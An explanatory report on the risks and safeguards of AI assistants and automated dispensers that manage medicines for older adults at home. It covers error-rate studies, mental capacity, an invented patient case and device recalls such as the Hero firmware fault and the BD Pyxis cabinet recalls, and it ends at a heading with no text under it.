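# AI assistants that manage medicines for older adults at home: risks and safeguards

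## How medicines are managed at home and what an AI assistant can control

A household assistant is AI software that helps manage a person's medicines at home. It may run on a speaker, a phone, a robot or a home dispenser, which is a locked or motorised box that releases doses on a schedule. Some assistants only announce when a medicine is due, while others do several jobs. *A Comprehensive Self-Medication Management System to Reduce Medication Errors* (Basapur, 2026) describes a device that gives reminders, releases pills, films the person taking them, keeps a log, alerts carers and offers decision support.

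Home care services in the Nordic countries already use machines that are simpler than AI assistants. *User Perception of Automated Dose Dispensed Medicine in Home Care* (Mertz, Tornbjerg and Nøhr, 2021) describes robots that dispense doses with no carer present. A carer visits to refill the machine when its supply runs low. AI products are newer and less studied. The National Council on Aging's *A New Era of Care* (2026) examines AI tools across American home care and reports very few rigorous, independent evaluations. Most of what is known about using machines to manage medicines therefore comes from simpler devices or from hospitals.

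The people who might use these assistants often take many medicines. *Prescription Drug Use Among US Adults* (Monroy-Iglesias, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40.7% of US adults aged 65 or over had taken five or more prescription drugs in the previous 30 days, based on a national survey from 2017 to March 2020, up from 21.9% in 1999–2000. The survey has since stopped collecting prescription data, so it won't provide a newer figure. *Polypharmacy Prevalence Among Older Adults* (Gatt Bonanno, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2025) puts the share at 36.2% across 27 European countries and Israel in 2021–22, rising from 30.0% at ages 65 to 74 to 49.4% at 85 and over. This count includes vitamins and medicines bought without a prescription, which the US survey mostly leaves out, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Care home residents take even more medicines, with an average of 6.8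 a month for each older resident in England, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Care home prescribing increases over four years, NHS data show* (2026).

### From prescription to swallowing

*Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events* (2019), a primer from AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare quality, divides a drug's route to the patient into four steps. A clinician orders the drug, choosing the dose, frequency and duration. Someone transcribes the order, or a computer passes it on. A pharmacist checks for allergies and interactions with other drugs, then dispenses it. In the last step, administration, someone has to get the right drug to the right person at the right time. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science and medicine, count a further step, monitoring the drug's effects on the patient.

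The early steps look much alike everywhere. The later ones don't.

| Step | Hospital | Care home | Private home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering | Hospital doctor | GP or other prescriber | GP or other prescriber |
| Transcribing | Clerk or electronic system | Trained staff update the home's medicines record | Pharmacy staff read the prescription; the person, a relative or a carer may then set up a dispenser |
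| Dispensing | Pharmacist | Pharmacist; staff check the delivery against the order | Pharmacist; whoever fills the pillbox or dispenser often works without a second check |
| Administration | Nurse | Trained staff, unless the resident manages alone | The person, a relative or a paid carer |
| Monitoring | Ward staff | Staff day to day, with a full review at least once a year | Mostly the person, between appointments |

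The care home column follows guidance from NICE, which writes clinical and care guidelines for England. Under this guidance, staff may record a dose only once the resident has taken it, and they must record when and why a medicine was not given. Employers must train the staff who give medicines and should review their competence every year.

NICE has separate guidance for paid carers who visit private homes. Before each dose, the carer should ask whether the person has already taken it and check the written record. The carer should then work through six "rights": the right person, medicine, route, dose and time, and the person's right to decline. CQC, the regulator of care services in England, distinguishes between carers who only prompt, those who help with packaging and those who administer the medicine. This guidance sets a standard for good practice and doesn't show that every carer meets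 it, but it is useful for judging a machine that takes over the visit.

In a home with no paid carer, the person taking the tablet or a relative makes the last check. AHRQ notes that patients and family caregivers make errors in taking or giving medicines at surprisingly high rates.

A dispensing error occurs when a pharmacy or home dispenser releases the wrong drug, strength or number of doses. An administration error occurs when what the person takes differs from what the prescriber ordered. If a home dispenser releases two tablets instead of one and the user notices the extra tablet and doesn't take it, she has prevented a dispensing error from becoming an administration error. An administration error can also happen when the dispenser works correctly, for example if she loses the tablet and misses her dose.

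### Five powers

An assistant can have any combination of five powers over these steps: reminding, recording, releasing or locking away doses, reporting to other people, and advising on or changing the schedule. Judging each power separately makes sense because they go wrong in different ways.

The main danger of a reminder is that it prompts a second dose, although the person can ignore it. Someone who took her tablet at half past seven and has forgotten may take another when the speaker chimes at eight. NICE deals with this risk by having the carer ask whether she has taken it and then check the record. An assistant with no record can only ask, so it has to rely on the memory of someone who needs reminders because she forgets.

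According to the review *Medication nonadherence*, digital packaging can log how many doses a patient accesses, and when. But a patient may access a dose without swallowing it. This matters because other people act on the log. A GP who sees high blood pressure beside a perfect record may reasonably prescribe a stronger tablet, even though the patient has been taking only half of the old ones. If a carer later makes sure that the patient takes every tablet, she will get a higher dose than she needed.

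When an assistant can release or lock away doses, a software error can affect which doses a person gets. A mistake in filling or programming a dispenser can repeat at every dose until someone notices. The lock, which prevents double dosing, can also keep a person from a medicine they need. CQC lists insulin and Parkinson's drugs among the medicines for which a late or missed dose may cause serious harm. If a dispenser releases a tablet when no one is there, anyone can take it at any time. CQC allows care workers to leave doses out for later only after they have agreed this with the person and assessed the risk.

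Reporting a problem with medicines can bring help. NICE wants carers to raise concerns when someone declines medicines, stockpiles them or seems to have side effects. It also wants the care plan to state whom to contact and what the person expects about confidentiality. In care homes, staff tell the prescriber about a continuing refusal if the resident agrees. An assistant that texts a son after every late tablet does so without first asking what the person wants, and may lead them to hide missed doses. *Medication nonadherence* quotes Hippocrates, around 400 BC, warning physicians that patients lie about taking what they have been prescribed.

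The last power, to advise or to change the schedule, is the prescriber's job, and a single mistake can persist for weeks. NICE sets out precautions even for a change that a doctor makes by telephone. The care provider's staff should write down who asked for the change and when, read it back, spell out the drug's name and, where possible, have the prescriber repeat it to a second person. Written confirmation should follow as soon as possible. An assistant that accepts a spoken remark such as "the doctor told me to stop the water tablet" has none of these protections unless its designers build them in.

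The opposite failure, in which a prescriber changes a medicine but the dispenser keeps releasing the old dose until someone reprograms it, probably deserves as much attention. NICE expects the prescriber to tell the person or a named contact, to put the change in writing or issue a new prescription, and to tell the pharmacy if necessary. None of these steps makes anyone responsible for reprogramming the dispenser.

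When an assistant has several functions, an error in one can spread to others. For example, a device might log a dose as taken whenever it releases a tablet, and send that log to the family. If a released tablet jams in the chute, the log will show a dose that wasn't taken and the family will be falsely reassured. Comparing the message with the log wouldn't reveal the error, because both rely on the same faulty signal.

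### Forgetting, declining and mental capacity

Most of these devices exist to improve adherence, which NICE defines as how far a patient's actions match the recommendations agreed with the prescriber. NICE estimates that between a third and a half of medicines for long-term conditions are not taken as recommended. Researchers usually measure adherence as the percentage of doses taken. This is convenient but a little crude, because a woman who takes every tablet for nine months and then stops scores the same over the year as one who forgets her tablets one day in four.

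The reason for a missed dose matters more than the number of missed doses. In what NICE describes as unintentional non-adherence, the patient wants to follow the treatment but something gets in the way, such as forgetting, confusing instructions, trouble using the medicine or its cost. In intentional non-adherence, the patient decides not to follow the treatment, usually because of their beliefs about the drug or what they want from it. The two overlap, since a patient who somewhat dislikes their tablets may forget them more easily.

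A reminder can help someone who forgets to take a medicine, but it only repeats the request more insistently to someone who has decided not to take it. Automated dispensing can also be a poor fit for people who have few problems with their medicines. Mertz and colleagues cite two studies in which about a third of patients using it were possibly poor candidates, some for this reason.

Software designers should also be careful with the word "error". The National Academies give a patient's failure to take a medicine as one example of a medication error. That usage works for counting what goes wrong in a health system, but in a household log it would group deliberate refusals with forgotten doses.

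Whether a refusal is a considered choice depends partly on mental capacity, the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* starts from the assumption that every adult has capacity. An unwise choice, a person's age or a diagnosis does not prove otherwise. A person lacks capacity for a decision only if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves her unable to do at least one of four things: understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a choice. Before concluding that she lacks capacity, others must take all practicable steps to help her decide. If she lacks it, they may decide for her only in her best interests and by a set procedure.

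Two features of this test are hard for software to handle. First, according to the official *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes*, capacity can fluctuate, and a person can lack it for one matter while having it for another. A setting that marks someone as "capable" or "not capable" on the day of installation can't reflect these differences. Second, retaining information for only a short time does not by itself rule out capacity. If a woman sensibly weighs up whether to take a tablet at nine but has forgotten the discussion by ten, her decision still counts.

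### An invented patient

Mrs Alder, an invented example, is 82, lives alone and has mild memory loss. She takes a diabetes tablet, a blood pressure tablet, a sleeping pill and an anticoagulant, which slows blood clotting and lowers her risk of a stroke. AHRQ lists anticoagulants and diabetes drugs among the common, useful medicines that account for most drug-related harm. It lists benzodiazepines, a family of sedatives, among the drugs whose harms generally outweigh their benefits in older adults.

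The table summarizes the usual pharmacology. A refused dose has the same physical effect as a missed one, so the refusal column describes what the refusal may be a sign of.

| Medicine | One missed dose | One doubled dose | What a refusal may signal | What the assistant needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anticoagulant | Weaker protection against clots, within about a day for some drugs | Higher risk of bleeding | Bruising, a nosebleed, or advice to pause before an operation | Exact drug, time of last dose, its missed-dose rule, any bleeding |
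| Diabetes tablet | Higher blood sugar, seldom urgent | Dangerously low blood sugar with some types; more often an upset stomach with metformin | Nausea, or no breakfast | Exact drug, whether she has eaten, any sugar reading |
| Blood pressure tablet | Usually little; suddenly stopping some types can cause a rebound | Dizziness, fainting, a fall | Dizziness on standing | Exact drug, recent readings, recent falls |
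| Sleeping pill | A bad night; withdrawal if she stops abruptly after long use | Heavy sedation, confusion, a fall | Often a sensible preference | Whether it is regular or only "when required", maximum dose, alcohol |

A second sleeping pill makes a fall more likely, and the anticoagulant makes a blow to the head much more serious, so the danger is greater than the rows suggest when read separately. A gap in the log isn't always a missed dose. If the prescriber ordered the sleeping pill "when required", Mrs Alder can leave it in the box without missing a dose, and an assistant that keeps reminding her to take it is pressing her to take a risky drug she doesn't want that night.

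Suppose that on Tuesday her dispenser releases the morning tablets at 8:02, and then the phone rings. At nine she asks the assistant whether she has taken them. The log shows only the release. If the assistant says yes and the tablets are still beside the phone, she misses a dose of her anticoagulant. If it releases another set and she has already taken the first, she gets a double dose of all three drugs. The assistant should say that the tablets came out at 8:02 and that it can't tell whether she swallowed them. It can ask her to look for them. If she doesn't find them, it should keep the next set locked and put her in touch with a pharmacist or a carer, because the safest course differs between the three drugs.

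On Thursday Mrs Alder refuses her blood pressure tablet. A carer following NICE's guidance would ask whether she was in pain or discomfort and consider offering it again a little later. She says she nearly fell in the bathroom after Wednesday's dose, which is a clear reason and one her GP needs to know. On Friday, feverish and muddled, she refuses the same tablet because she thinks it belongs to her late husband. The log shows two refusals of the same drug on consecutive mornings. Only someone who heard what she said and could judge whether she understood the choice each day would know that the refusals call for different responses.

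## Error rates found by observing automated dispensing

Most of the evidence on how often automated dispensers release the wrong tablets comes from hospitals and pharmacies, where trained staff load the machines and usually check what comes out.

### Ways of counting errors

Researchers can watch staff give out medicines and compare each dose with the prescription. They can also check the contents of filled pillboxes or sachets, or collect the reports that staff file when they notice a mistake.

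The method used to count errors can affect the measured error rate more than the dispensing machine does. *Systematic review of the health and societal effects of medication organisation devices* describes a study in which researchers watched pharmacy staff fill 190 pill organisers and found errors in 44.7% of them. When staff reported their own errors, the rate was 5.7%. People may make more mistakes when someone is watching, and the researchers also used a stricter definition of an error, so staff hiding or overlooking errors doesn't explain the whole gap. Still, Mertz and colleagues cite an estimate from Denmark's patient safety authority that health organisations report only 10–20% of their medication errors.

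Figures from intensive care differ even more. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses* summarizes a French study by Chapuis and colleagues, in which the error rate before automation was 20.4% of opportunities for error. *Digital Health Revolution in Saudi Arabia* describes another intensive care study, which relied on the unit's own reporting system and found an administration error rate of 0.046% before automation. The two studies didn't count quite the same things, but differences in nursing can't plausibly explain a more than 400-fold gap. Most of it probably comes from errors that nobody noticed or that staff wouldn't have called errors.

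Error rates also depend on the denominator. The *Care homes' use of medicines study* found 187 dispensing errors in UK care homes, which amounted to 9.8% of opportunities for error, but 36.7% of residents had at least one. Residents take several medicines each, so small risks add up. If each dose has a chance p of being wrong and errors are independent, someone taking n doses has a 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ chance of at least one error. With p at 1% and 12 doses a day, that chance is 11% on any one day and 97% over a month.

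Error rates also depend on what the researchers counted as an error. The 9.8% rate in the care home study includes labelling errors, which affected 7.3% of dispensed items. Only 2.3% of items had the wrong contents, so treating 9.8% as the share of wrong tablets would overstate that share about fourfold.

### A geriatric ward in France

The hospital study closest to this subject, *Effect of automated drug distribution systems on medication error rates* (Cousein, Mareville and colleagues, 2014), compared a 40-bed short-stay geriatric unit in Valenciennes before and after it automated its supply of medicines. Patients were about 84 years old on average and took 12 medicines a day.

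Before the change, nurses copied doctors' paper orders onto a sheet and prepared the doses from a large stock on the ward. Afterwards, a robot in the pharmacy packed single doses into labelled bags and strung each patient's bags on a ring in the order they were due that day. Technicians checked each ring and put it in the patient's drawer. A dispensing cabinet on the ward supplied drugs when the robot wasn't running.

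Researchers accompanied the nurses on 28 medicine rounds in 2010 and 31 in 2012. They recorded every oral medicine each patient received and compared it with the prescription. They calculated error rates out of all doses given plus all prescribed doses left out. They had instructions to stop a nurse who seemed about to cause harm, but never had to.

| Type of error | Ward stock (615 opportunities) | Automated supply (783 opportunities) |
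|---|---|---|
| Dose left out | 34 | 32 |
| Wrong dose | 15 | 4 |
| Wrong drug | 18 | 1 |
| Wrong time | 7 | 4 |
| Total | 74 | 41 |

Cousein and colleagues estimated that the error rate fell by 53%, from 10.6% before automated dispensing to 5.0% after, allowing for clustering of errors by patient and by nurse. The share of patients with at least one error fell less, by about a third, from 30.4% to 19.9%.

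The researchers then repeated the calculation with a broader definition of error, accepting a dose as correct only if its packaging was intact and still showed the drug's name and strength. Under the old ward-stock system, many tablets reached the bedside out of their packaging, and the observers could identify them only by colour and shape. The ward-stock error rate was now 49.0%. The automated rate didn't change, because every dose arrived with a label, so automation now appeared to cut errors by 89.9%.

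The 53% figure is the better guide to how many more patients got what their doctor prescribed, because most of the additional errors under the broader definition were correct tablets without a name on them. Missing names are still a weakness, since a nurse can't check a tablet she can't identify. A home dispenser that drops loose tablets into a cup would make an error at every dose under the broader definition, even if it never released a wrong tablet. The person taking them would have to know each tablet by sight to catch a mistake.

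Omissions made up 32 of the 41 errors that remained. Their rate fell a little, from 5.5% to 4.1% of opportunities, because the observers watched more doses in the second period. But automation reduced omissions far less than wrong-drug errors, for reasons largely unrelated to the robot's accuracy. The pharmacy packed each day's doses in advance, so a drug that a doctor ordered later was missing from the ring. Nurses were supposed to fetch it from the cabinet or call the pharmacy but didn't always do so. The robot also ran only five days a week, and drugs outside the hospital's approved list were delayed until a doctor agreed to a substitute.

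Some of the omissions may have been good care. If a nurse held back a dose because of the patient's condition, the researchers counted it as an error unless the doctor had clearly marked the drug "as needed".

Four doctors, who didn't know which period each error came from, also rated how serious the errors were. The ward had fewer errors after automation, but they were nearly as serious. The doctors judged that 10.7% of them called for treatment or some other intervention, compared with 12.2% before automation.

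It is hard to say how much of the improvement was due to the machines. The study had no comparison ward, and the two periods were about a year and a half apart. Computerised prescribing and a daily check of orders by a pharmacist began at the same time as the robot. The fall in wrong-drug errors from 18 to 1 is too large to be due to chance, but the pharmacist's checks may account for part of it.

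Chapuis and colleagues compared an intensive care unit that automated its dispensing with another unit that did not. The error rate fell from 20.4% to 13.5% in the automated unit but barely changed in the other, from 19.3% to 18.6%. Most errors caused no harm, and automation did not reduce the number that did. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a 2025 review of dispensing cabinets, includes a controlled Danish study on blood disease wards, where errors fell under a system that combined a cabinet with electronic records and barcode scanning when nurses gave the drugs. Staff can sometimes override a cabinet's usual checks, and few homes have barcode scanning of this kind.

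The pooled evidence is weaker than these individual studies suggest. *Tackling medication errors* (Guntschnig, Barbosa and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2020 meta-analysis that found no strong evidence that automated dispensing reduces errors compared with manual dispensing. The paper still recommends investing in automated dispensing, partly because other research suggests that cabinets can reduce omitted and delayed doses. The gains seem to depend heavily on which system a hospital had before and what else it changed, so crediting them to automation in general would overstate the evidence.

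### A pharmacy robot in Japan

Takase, Masumoto and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the safety and efficiency of robotic dispensing systems*, studied a hospital pharmacy in Kobe. The main robot there automates only part of the dispensing. It moves the bin holding the ordered medicine to a slot, a person takes out the quantity shown on a screen, and a camera or scale confirms the amount. A pharmacist then verifies the result, as was done before the robot was introduced.

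In the six months studied before the change, pharmacists caught 324 errors in 158,548 medication orders (0.204%). Another 24 errors (0.015%) left the pharmacy and were found later by ward staff or patients. In three months of 2021, with support staff operating the robot, pharmacists caught 50 errors in 114,111 orders (0.044%) and missed two (0.002%). Neither of those two involved a wrong drug, strength or quantity.

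These rates are much lower than the 5.0% in Valenciennes, but the two studies measured different things. Takase and colleagues counted only errors that were made in the pharmacy and that someone noticed and recorded. They also calculated rates per medication order, and one order can cover weeks of tablets, so a single wrong order could put dozens of wrong doses into a home.

The pharmacist's check accounts for much of the final accuracy. With the robot in use, staff recorded 52 errors, and pharmacists stopped 50 of them. Without that check, 0.046% of orders would have left the pharmacy with an error, 26 times the actual rate. Someone who fills a dispenser at home usually has nobody to check it.

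Many of the remaining errors happened outside the robot. Of the 50 that pharmacists caught, 32 were wrong quantities, mostly of medicines that staff scanned with a handheld device and counted themselves. Staff also put medicines into bags with the wrong label. About one in six of the hospital's oral and topical medicines couldn't go into the robot because they needed refrigeration or strict legal control, or came in large packages. Home dispensers have a similar gap. A machine that handles tablets can't manage insulin or eye drops, so someone has to keep track of those separately.

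### Machine-packed sachets

Dose sachets are closer to home use. A machine at a pharmacy or central packing unit puts all the tablets a person takes at one time into a small bag, printed with the person's details, the contents and the time. In Finland, about 120,000 people use these bags, which come in two-week supplies (Tiirinki and Vuorio, 2026, *Lessons learned from the safety investigation of an omitted dose-dispensed medicine*).

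The dispensing machines themselves are very accurate. Palttala, Heinämäki and colleagues (2013), in *Towards more reliable automated multi-dose dispensing*, analysed six months of data from nine machines. The typical dose error was a tablet in the wrong place, such as the afternoon bag instead of the morning one. Cheung, van den Bemt and colleagues (2014), in *Medication Incidents Related to Automated Dose Dispensing in Community Pharmacies and Hospitals*, give the error rates as 0.007% to 0.010%. Broken or damaged tablets were about twice as common. Jokela (2023), in *Effect of automated dose dispensing on medication safety incidents*, quotes an even lower error rate of 0.004%, but this figure comes from a sachet supplier whose employee co-supervised the thesis.

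These figures cover errors only up to the end of packing. Cheung and colleagues describe a Dutch study of nursing homes that used machine-packed medicines, in which observers found 428 errors in 2,025 administrations (21.2%). In 312 cases staff used the wrong technique, such as crushing a tablet incorrectly, and in 77 they gave the medicine at least an hour early or late. Without these two types of error, the rate was still about 2%, roughly 200 times that of the packing machines.

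Jokela found a similar pattern in 1,262 medication incident reports from home care in one Finnish municipality between 2010 and 2022. About 90% concerned administration, and only 0.5%, or about six reports, involved automated packing errors. These are shares of reports, so they don't give an error rate for sachets. The municipality also did not move all its home care patients to sachets until 2015.

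### Accurate machines and outdated lists

The sachet machines' low error rates show only how closely the medicines released match the schedule loaded into the machine. If that schedule doesn't match the current prescription, a machine can follow it perfectly and still give someone the wrong medicine.

Suppose Mrs Alder's GP stops her blood pressure tablet, but the dispenser still releases it each day with her three other tablets. A quarter of the tablets released no longer match her prescription, but an observer who checked them only against the dispenser's schedule would record no errors.

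Reports from Dutch community pharmacies suggest that similar mistakes are common among sachet incidents. Cheung and colleagues analysed 227 incidents and found that 43.6% arose while staff were entering prescriptions and dosing details into the computer, compared with 18.9% while the bags were being filled. A change in the person's medicines was the immediate cause in 24.2% of incidents, and the researchers couldn't identify a cause in about half. These percentages are rough because the two researchers who classified the incidents initially agreed on the stage in only 44.1% of cases. Calculating an error rate would also require knowing how many sachets the pharmacies supplied.

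Changing a sachet by hand can introduce more errors. In ten of the Dutch incidents, staff forgot to take a tablet out of a bag, and in three they removed the wrong one. Two patients took medicines from old stocks at home without realising that their sachets already contained them. A home dispenser could lead to the same double dosing if nobody removes the old medicines when it arrives.

In the Finnish case that Tiirinki and Vuorio discuss, someone had paused a patient's existing medicines in the computer system, and the list didn't show clearly which ones were on hold. The order sent to the packing unit then omitted one medicine. Pharmacists surveyed during the investigation said high-risk points included medication changes, starting or stopping sachets, combining them with ordinary packs, and continuing them after an outpatient visit.

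List errors can go unnoticed for a long time. In *Illuminating determinants of implementation of non-dispensing pharmacist services in home care*, an interviewee describes a tablet that was missing from a patient's sachets for two months. If it was a once-daily tablet, the patient missed about 60 doses. Nurses in the same study spent several hours every other week comparing sachets with the latest medication lists, and often had to repack them. Swedish nurses interviewed for *Managing Multiple Medications and Their Packaging for Older People* preferred sachets and considered them safer, but they also checked a sample before the rolls went to patients.

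Medication lists are often wrong before automated dispensing begins. Jokela cites a Finnish study of people starting to use sachets, in which only 14% of medication lists were complete. Pharmacies made changes for 93% of the customers. Many of the changes were technical, but 46% of customers had a change to the treatment itself. A family that copied an old list into a new dispenser would skip this review, and the dispenser would repeat any mistakes in the list.

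### What an error rate means over a year

Someone who takes 12 doses a day takes 4,380 a year, so an error rate of 0.1% means about four errors a year. Mrs Alder, who takes four tablets a day, could expect one or two. The table applies several of the rates above to 4,380 doses. The conversion is rough because the hospital and nursing home figures include errors by staff.

| Error rate | Origin of the figure | Errors a year at 12 doses a day |
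|---|---|---|
| 0.004% | Supplier's figure for sachets, quoted by Jokela | 0.2, or one in about six years |
| 0.007–0.010% | Sachet machines, cited by Cheung and colleagues | 0.3–0.4, or one every two to three years |
| 0.1% | Illustration | 4.4 |
| 5.0% | Automated geriatric ward, Cousein and colleagues | 219 |
| 21.2% | Dutch nursing homes, cited by Cheung and colleagues | 929 |

An average of 4.4 wrong doses per home per year could mean that almost every home has a few isolated errors, or that one home in 14 goes without a daily tablet for two months while the others have no errors. The second pattern is more dangerous for many medicines, because the effects of repeated missed doses can build up. An outdated medicine list tends to produce this second pattern.

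The harm also depends on the drug. For Mrs Alder, a doubled anticoagulant is a much bigger worry than a missed blood pressure tablet. If one of the 12 daily doses is an anticoagulant and every dose is equally likely to be wrong, an error rate of 0.1% would affect the anticoagulant about once every three years. But some tablets may be more prone to errors than others. Palttala and colleagues found that round, film-coated, small or medium-sized tablets without a line for splitting them suited the packing machines best. If someone's riskiest medicine is a large tablet with such a line, the average error rate across all tablets could understate the danger to that person.

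### The missing figure for home dispensers

A search found no independent per-dose error rate for home dispensers. The research that Mertz and colleagues reviewed mostly concerns adherence and user satisfaction. In one survey of 1,465 users of automated dispensing, 93% said it helped them take the correct dose, but this is users' opinion rather than measured accuracy. A small Finnish study looked for malfunctions in patients' homes, with 17 people in its first phase and 27 in its second, but the review's summary of the study gives no error rate.

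Much of the other literature is about machines that few people have used. *A Systematic Review on Pill and Medication Dispensers from a Human-Centered Perspective* (Gargioni, Fogli and Baroni, 2024) covered 56 papers, of which 35 described designs or very early prototypes and only eight studied commercial products. Recalls, such as that of the Hero home dispenser, can reveal faults but don't show how often those faults occur per dose.

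A study of manageable size could produce a useful figure. If testers check 3,000 independent releases and find no errors, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.1%. Ten homes, each with 12 doses a day, would produce that many releases in 25 days. Showing a rate below 0.01%, roughly the level of the sachet machines, would take ten times as many. The testers would need to spread the checks over many machines, because faults in a single dispenser tend to repeat. They would also need to compare each release with both the current prescription and the programmed schedule.

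## Device recalls and incident reports

Recall notices describe how home dispensers have failed in ordinary use, but they don't supply the missing error rate. In the United States, a recall can be a software update, a new warning or a change to the manual, and doesn't have to involve sending anything back. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices there, grades recalls from class I, the most serious, to class III.

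### The Hero dispenser in July 2021

The Hero is a home dispenser with a companion phone app. Its maker, Hero Health, advertises that the app can remind both the user and a caregiver when a dose is due. In 2021 the company sent out an update to the dispenser's firmware, its built-in software. According to the FDA's notice, *Class 2 Device Recall Hero Model 100 (H100)* (2021), an updated dispenser could release a dose but record it as not released. It might then prompt the user to release the same dose again, while the app showed the first one as not yet taken.

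On 2 July 2021 Hero emailed its customers an urgent notice telling them to press Skip if the dispenser prompted them for a dose it had already released that day. Corrected firmware would install automatically on connected dispensers at about 2 a.m. the next day. Customers could also start the update from the menu, ideally at least half an hour before a dose was due. Dispensers without Wi-Fi couldn't receive the update, so Hero asked customers who had one to contact its support line before continuing to use it. The recall covered 12,039 units with the faulty firmware.

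Suppose Mrs Alder owned one of these dispensers. At eight o'clock it releases her morning tablets and she takes them, but a little later it prompts her again. She should press Skip, but she would have to remember the first release to know that, and she has the dispenser because her memory is unreliable. Her son opens the app at work, sees the dose wrongly recorded as untaken, and phones to remind her. His call, based on the same wrong entry as the prompt, gives her a second reason to believe she missed her tablets and makes a double dose more likely. If she releases a second set, she will take twice the intended dose of all three morning drugs.

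Poison Control, a US advice service, says people commonly double their medicines by forgetting that they have already taken a dose or by "catching up" on a missed one. The Hero fault could cause both mistakes.

The advice to press Skip could also cause a missed dose. If her son reads the email and tells her to skip any repeated prompt, she may skip a dose that never came out. With a weekly pillbox, they could check by looking in the Friday morning compartment, but with a dispenser that stores tablets in bulk, someone has to count what is left and know how many there were before.

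Hero quickly corrected the fault for anyone with a working connection. The notice doesn't show how long the fault had lasted before the email, or whether anyone took a double dose. FDA created its public record of the recall on 10 September, ten weeks after the email, so a relative relying on the FDA database would have learned of the fault long after the update. FDA extended its early alerts, which warn of potentially significant risks, to all types of device in September 2025, according to its *Medical Device Safety* page.

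### Similar faults in hospital cabinets

BD Pyxis dispensing cabinets have a much longer record of recalls. Staff choose a medicine on a screen, and the cabinet unlocks the drawer or pocket that should contain it. In December 2022 the manufacturer, CareFusion 303, began a recall after customers complained that the software could list a different medicine from the one in the pocket. According to AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-0928-2023* (2023), a patient could have received the wrong drug or dose. A nurse might have caught the mistake by reading the printed label on the pocket, which still matched the contents, but loose tablets from a home dispenser have no such label.

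Other faults made it easier to load the wrong medicine. In July 2024 the company warned that software could print the wrong bin on a restocking label. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall BD Pyxis QFill Replenishment Station* (2024) lists only three affected units, and the company told staff to trust the screen over the label and to check the bin's contents. A recall that November covered cabinets that could open the wrong pocket. According to RecallCheck's *BD Pyxis CII Safe ES* (2024), someone could then take out the wrong medicine or refill the cabinet with it. The refill error is more worrying in a home, where a relative may load several weeks of tablets at once.

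The counting fault of March 2025 is closer to Hero's. For some medicines, a cabinet prompts the user to count what is in the pocket and compares the count with its record. itsrecalled's *CareFusion 303, Inc. recalls BD Pyxis MedBank Mini* (2025) reproduces the official explanation that the software couldn't work out discrepancies in this count, so it recorded the wrong quantity. The pocket could also open more often than the transaction required, and a patient might get more than the intended dose. RegDataLab's *Z-1545-2025 Class II Ongoing* (2025) lists 7,357 units.

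The company notified customers of another bug in these cabinets on the same day. When staff restocked a single bin in a certain way, the software could enter each step twice and double the recorded stock. The likely harm was delay, because a cabinet that lists twenty tablets but holds ten will run out unexpectedly. Hero's record showed too few tablets released, so the danger there was a second dose. In both cases the tablets were in the right place, and the harm would come from someone acting on the false record.

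FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall BD Pyxis MedBank Mini* (2025) lists safeguards for hospital staff to use when the software is wrong: checking the total dose against the prescriber's order, scanning the barcode where possible, recounting the pocket when numbers disagree, and having a backup such as a key, an emergency supply or another cabinet nearby. Mrs Alder has only one machine and no colleague to help, but her family could copy some of these safeguards by keeping an up-to-date medicines list and the pharmacy's number beside the dispenser, and by counting the leftover tablets at each refill.

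Updates introduced both Hero's fault and the one that led to a Pyxis recall in November 2025. New firmware for one type of Pyxis drawer could produce a duplicate address and make the drawer fail, according to AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-0962-2026*. An automatic update can fix or break thousands of machines overnight. A manufacturer can limit the damage by testing each update on a small number of machines first.

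### Lost connections and withdrawn services

A dispensing cabinet that loses its connection may keep using old information. A website that collects device notices, beudamed, lists a February 2025 recall of cabinets that could disconnect from the server during a large data transfer and stop receiving updates. This could lead to incorrect treatment. Another recall, from December 2025, involved late updates about patients and their medicines. Similarly, if a pharmacist removed a tablet from an online schedule while a home dispenser was offline, the dispenser could keep dispensing the tablet even though the pharmacist's screen showed the new schedule.

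Power cuts can prevent people from getting their medicine out at all. In January 2025 the makers of Pyxis cabinets strengthened their warnings about delayed access after a power loss or malfunction. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall BD Pyxis* (2025) sets out the advice to keep the keys on site, train staff to open the cabinet by hand and have a written plan for downtime. An older person living alone needs equivalent arrangements, and leaving the only dispenser key with a daughter two hours away is not enough.

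The March 2022 recall of MedMinder's home dispenser concerned its emergency alert functions, not its release of tablets. The dispenser reminds people to take their medicines and could also connect them to an emergency call centre. AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-1254-2022* (2022) records that the emergency watch or pendant would no longer connect to the alert system on any model, and that older models without a screen also lost their medical alert button. Because the dispenser could still release tablets on time, a user might not realise that the alert had stopped working, and might fall, press the pendant and wait for help.

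An alert can also fail because the software never creates it. In 2016 Philips Visicu recalled eCareCoordinator, a program that clinical staff use to schedule tasks for patients, such as taking their blood pressure. RecallCheck's *eCareCoordinator allows the customer to schedule patient tasks* (2016) describes an error in the program's adherence check that stopped it from raising a flag. A nurse who saw no flag could reasonably have assumed that the patient was following the plan. Relatives who get messages only about missed doses face the same problem, because the absence of a message can mean either that no dose was missed or that the messages have stopped.

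The table groups these recalls by type of failure. The last column suggests what a household could do about each.

| Failure | Recalls | Possible result | Precaution at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| False record | Hero, 2021; Pyxis counting and restocking faults, 2025 | Double dose, or an empty machine | Count the tablets before releasing a dose again |
| Wrong loading | Pyxis record mismatch, 2022; wrong label and wrong pocket, 2024 | The same wrong drug at every dose | Have a second person compare the contents with the current list |
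| Lost connection or power | Pyxis server and power faults, 2025 | Old schedule, or no access | Confirm changes on the machine itself; keep a key nearby |
| Missing alert or withdrawn service | MedMinder, 2022; eCareCoordinator, 2016 | Nobody comes to help | Test the alarm regularly; send a daily "all working" message |

A search of US records found no home dispenser recalls after MedMinder's. Newer dispensers may be more reliable, or their faults may be missing from public records.

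### What recalls leave out

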